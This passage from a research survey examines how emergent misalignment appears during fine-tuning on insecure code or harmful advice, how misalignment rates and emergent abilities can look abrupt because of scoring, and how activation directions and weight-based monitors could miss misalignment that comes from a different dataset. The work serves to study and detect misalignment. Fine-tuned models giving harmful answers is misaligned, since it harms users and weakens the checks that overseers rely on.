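The evidence against the signature also has gaps. Rao and colleagues measured the turn in the rank-1 run, but compared it with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run, where events could happen at different steps. They tested behaviour only every 25 steps, on one model and mainly one dataset. The later phases also started from an adapter that had already learned a direction, so retraining might only have had to strengthen or weaken the push along that direction, with no turn.

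Even so, the result weakens the case for using the turn as a warning sign of misalignment. A monitor has to work in runs with different adapters and histories, and here the measure fluctuated without any consistent relation to behaviour. The turn may still be part of how misalignment first develops in the original set-up. Testing this would require measuring turns and answers at closely spaced checkpoints of the same runs, with several seeds.

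### How sudden the misalignment is

The usual measure can itself make the change look abrupt. Suppose the judge's alignment scores at each checkpoint follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls by 10 points from one checkpoint to the next. The share of answers below the cutoff of 30 is:

| Average alignment score | Answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% |
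| 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

The average falls steadily, while the share of misaligned answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the prompts. It proposes measuring eight behaviours separately, because models with similar overall rates can differ widely in which behaviours changed. Comparing whole output distributions requires no cutoff but still depends on the prompts.

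Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, plotted misalignment against the training loss instead of the training step. In most cases, misalignment rose gradually as the loss fell, roughly with the logarithm of the loss. This is evidence against a threshold in how well the model has learned its training data. Misalignment could still jump over training steps, because the loss sometimes fell quickly and then levelled off. Whether the change looks like a transition therefore depends partly on which variable it is plotted against.

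Schreiber and Goldstein tracked when misalignment appeared in the checkpoints of 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code, each with two random seeds. Seven runs became misaligned, and only two models did so with both seeds. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to that of a copy trained on secure code until step 8 of 40, then fell sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the task, which was also the average at the last safe checkpoint across the seven misaligned runs.

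They defined the last safe checkpoint as the latest one with no statistically significant loss of alignment. A smaller loss could have begun earlier without being detected, so the true gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned may be shorter. The gap also depends on the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. Reckless medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the harmful behaviour in their test.

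These findings conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules and found none that gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein's early checkpoints performed the task almost as well as later ones, but performance can level off while the loss keeps falling. In that case, further training would keep increasing misalignment while adding little skill, without any new mechanism forming.

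### Choosing prompts that reveal the change

Li and colleagues found a way to predict which prompts will reveal emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they ran the model on the training questions and on 822 test prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. They measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average for the training questions. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to this average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

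That figure probably overstates how well the method predicts the answer to any one prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. But the original models showed almost no such relationship, so fine-tuning must have produced most of it. Someone watching a fine-tuning run could use these distances to choose a probe set in advance, making the search more sensitive to this kind of spread. Such a probe set would be less useful for detecting a change that does not start from the training questions.

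When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. Like the effect of answer length, this shows that researchers need to control for the form of their data before attributing a change to its meaning.

The results also complicate any search for a common internal cause. Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in a similar format, such as medical and financial advice, whose directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.77 in one model. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment.

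Schreiber and Goldstein discuss a proposal by Fierro and Roger to detect emergent misalignment during training by comparing weight updates with a known misalignment direction, without testing the model's answers. If the direction depends on the data, a monitor built from one dataset could miss misalignment caused by another.

### Finding a change without its circuit

Output methods don't depend on such a direction, but they can't locate the parts of the model responsible for a change. In the Pythia runs, Arnold and colleagues could only use timing to match a peak in the outputs with a rapid change in one layer's weights. To establish a link, they would have to intervene, for example by restoring the layer's earlier weights and checking whether the earlier outputs return. In emergent misalignment, a plain-language order parameter can show that harmful answers are part of the change, but it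 can't identify the circuit that produces them.

Comparing outputs can also miss a change of circuit. The networks of Singh and colleagues switched from copying labels to remembering them, but comparing their outputs on ordinary examples would have shown little. Prompts with swapped labels would have revealed the switch, but the researchers knew to use them only because they already suspected two strategies.

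## Comparing models of different sizes and random seeds

Methods for detecting transitions usually follow one network through training. Researchers can also train a family of models that differ in size or random seed and look for the point in the family where an ability appears. Model size or seed then replaces the training step as the control parameter.

### Matching parts between separate networks

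The third attention head in a given layer is the same head at two checkpoints of one training run, even if its function has changed. Components of separately trained networks can't be matched by position. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect neurons in the same position in two networks to have the same function. Models can also have different numbers of components. For example, Pythia 1B has 128 attention heads and OLMo 1B has 256.

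Researchers therefore have to match parts, usually by what they do, before they can say that a circuit differs between two models. Xu, who tracked induction heads and attention sinks in three models, gave every head the same tests and compared the heads that passed. In all three models, no head in the first two layers became a sink at any sampled checkpoint, and the earliest sinks formed higher up, mostly in the middle of the network. But this comparison covers only kinds of head that somebody has already defined. Matching individual heads would be harder, since even within one run many of the heads that form the induction circuit are later replaced.

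Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from another seed. Most evidence on emergence with scale therefore comes from test scores.

### Abilities that seem to need a large model

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models began to score well above zero at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues stressed that better data or training can lower such thresholds.

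Researchers can misjudge what scale will do. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be responsible, but Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

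Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and only a perfect answer counts, it scores p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
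|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

Each row has one fewer wrong token on average than the row before, but most of the rise in the score comes in the last two steps. A small test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.6, a test with 100 questions has about a 55% chance of recording no right answers, in which case the model seems to lack the ability.

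Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the abilities that annotators had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, an exact match with the target text or a correct multiple-choice answer.

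This is a strong argument against treating a jump in such a score as evidence of an internal transition, but weaker evidence that nothing abrupt happened. The GPT-3 comparison used only four widely spaced model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a jump between sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent.

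Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved with model size even while the scores were still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps to credit.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail score but gradual under a finer one. The pass-or-fail score may be right for someone using the model, since a program with one wrong token may not run, but the finer score is more informative for someone looking for a new circuit.

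### Thresholds that survive continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used training loss as the control parameter because size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. A small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on little. The team trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

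On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues found the same threshold on the two sets of exam questions when they used a continuous score, the probability that the model gave to the right option.

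Du and colleagues also found a weakness in the Brier score, the continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for multiple-choice tests. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve when a model becomes less confident, even if it doesn't know any more answers. In their models, the Brier score improved above the threshold but was still no better than this uniform guess. Some of the smooth curves in the earlier work could have the same cause.

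Performance climbs gradually below the threshold of 2.2, so the threshold is better evidence that an ability starts at a definite point than that it arrives all at once. The number applies only to this mix of text and this tokenizer.

For some tasks, the architecture sets a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. This minimum doesn't depend on how performance is scored, but a model with enough layers may still fail to learn the task.

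### Two outcomes at the same size

Most plots of ability against size show one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from 200 random seeds at each size. Their main task was adding long numbers, with the digits of the answer written in reverse order. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

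At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the models became wider or deeper, the share that succeeded generally rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high when the successful group became the larger one.

Suppose someone trains one model at each of five sizes, where every run scores either 0% or 100% and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% from smallest to largest. The average score over many seeds would rise in a straight line, but a series of single runs has a 57% chance of showing one clean jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In most of the remaining cases, the score goes up and down. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

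Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the split came from all-or-nothing scoring. For each answer, they took the largest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously as the model's predictions change. The models still formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the split. However, a jump between two single runs can still mislead people about the effect of model size.

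Successful runs did appear suddenly as models got larger, at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth and at two heads per layer when they varied width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so someone who plotted one run per size would probably overestimate how large a model has to be to succeed.

Repeating this with full-scale language models would take too much compute, so researchers took two small Qwen models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group with accuracy near 0% and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Across these runs, the distribution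 of loss on the right answers also had more than one peak, while the distribution of overall training loss had only one. With the same mix, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around or above chance.

The group near 0% failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split mainly reflects a formatting skill. All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained weights in most layers, so they are less independent than 80 models trained from scratch.

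In a third experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different answers. Most six-layer models learned the structural rule and scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were individually more consistent but differed more from one another. The odds of learning a given rule also sometimes shifted abruptly. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of sentences that favour the structural rule to 10%, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80%.

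Biderman and colleagues measured only outputs and losses, but they cite separate work in which groups of models with different scores also used different internal mechanisms. This suggests that a split in scores can help show where circuits differ.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much ordinary pretraining varies with the seed. They trained nine new copies of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which gave ten runs per size with the originals. Each copy had different starting weights and a different arrangement of the training data.

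Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Both had sudden spikes in their training loss, so training seems to have gone wrong in them. The unsuccessful addition models of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had learned their training task.

Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers. van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the original using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.7 early in training, perhaps because all the models started with the same wrong default answer, and later settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 would mean two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time.

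This stability is compatible with the split outcomes in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. The Pythia benchmarks cover broad skills, and every model scored at chance on the harder ones, so these runs provide little evidence about abilities close to their threshold. Ten seeds can also miss a rare ability, since one that appears in 10% of runs will be absent from all ten about 35% of the time. A test on one finished model is therefore weak evidence about whether another run of the same size would gain a rare ability.

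Circuits formed at more similar times across model sizes than the jumps in scores might suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which induction heads and several other kinds of head emerged in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion training tokens, regardless of model size. If small models already have these parts, a jump in scores that appears only in larger models must come from something else, such as stronger versions of the same circuits or new combinations of them. Nobody has yet traced one of the classic jumps to either.

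### Forecasting a jump from smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether models that still perform at chance can show when larger ones will succeed. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task moves the threshold towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. Like Du and colleagues, they placed models on a scale of pretraining loss L. They described performance as

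performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

which stays flat at B until the loss falls below the threshold E and then rises in a straight line. The "emergence law" describes how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

They fit all the constants together to results from many fine-tuned models. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning. With k = 0.04, α = 1 and C = 1.8, for instance, the law gives:

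| Examples | Loss at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.08 |
| 250 | 2.02 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.86 |

A model whose loss has reached 2.0 has passed the first three thresholds, so researchers can measure them and extrapolate to the fourth.

Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

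| Test | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These margins are useful for planning a training run, but the tests were retrospective. Snell and colleagues chose four tasks that larger models were already known to solve. On GSM8K, they counted the earliest successful forecast even though a slightly later one had narrowly failed. The tolerance of 0.1 in loss also allows for a large difference in model size. They forecast that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with a range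 of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model to check it on.

Using checkpoints from one run in place of models of different sizes avoids training many models, and the finding that models with equal loss perform alike supports this approach. But the checkpoints all share one seed. If outcomes near the threshold split into two groups across seeds, a forecast should give the odds of success at each size, which can't be estimated from a single run.

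The method also needs a named task with training examples, so it can't search for an ability that nobody has thought of. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up the formation of a circuit that would have formed later, or bring out one that already exists. If the circuit already exists, a search of the smaller model's internals could in principle find it before the ability appears in ordinary use.

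### Comparing internals without a named ability

Such a search would have to compare models of different sizes without specifying in advance what to look for, and little has been shown about how to do this. The training maps in *PolyPythias* come close because they use only statistics of the weights. Van der Wal and colleagues made them using the hidden Markov method of Hu and colleagues, with five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outlier runs entered one state early and later returned to an earlier one, and they began to deviate long before their scores fell.

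Maps fitted to some small models also worked on a larger one. Van der Wal and colleagues used the states learned from the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter models to label the checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter runs, then counted how often each run visited each state. A regression on these counts explained 96–97% of the variation in final accuracy, but only 18% when the states came from the 14-million-parameter model.

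The high figures are less impressive than they look, because the regression fits several adjustable numbers to only ten runs, and one very poor run accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variation. At the other sizes, where no run failed, maps fitted to the same models explained between 3% and 75% of the variation. The maps also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably. They are better at identifying a failed run than at forecasting a new ability. Van der Wal and colleagues have not linked the states to any circuit, and they suggest that finding such links may require altering training, because the early changes of state happen at such similar times in every run.

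Arnold and colleagues' method of comparing outputs could in principle use model size as its control parameter. They tested Pythia models of four sizes but did not scan across them. Scanning across sizes would be harder than scanning across training steps, because a model family has few sizes on either side of a suspected transition. Separately trained models also differ for reasons unrelated to size, so a difference between a 160- and a 410-million-parameter model is hard to interpret without knowing how much two 410-million-parameter models differ. The *PolyPythias* runs would make it possible to measure this.

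The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues describe the features these learn as unstable across seeds, so a feature found only in the larger model may come from the dictionary's random initialization. The token clusters in *Towards Spectroscopy* don't depend on a dictionary and could help with matching. But to find a transition, researchers would need a cluster that is missing below some size in nearly every seed and present above it.
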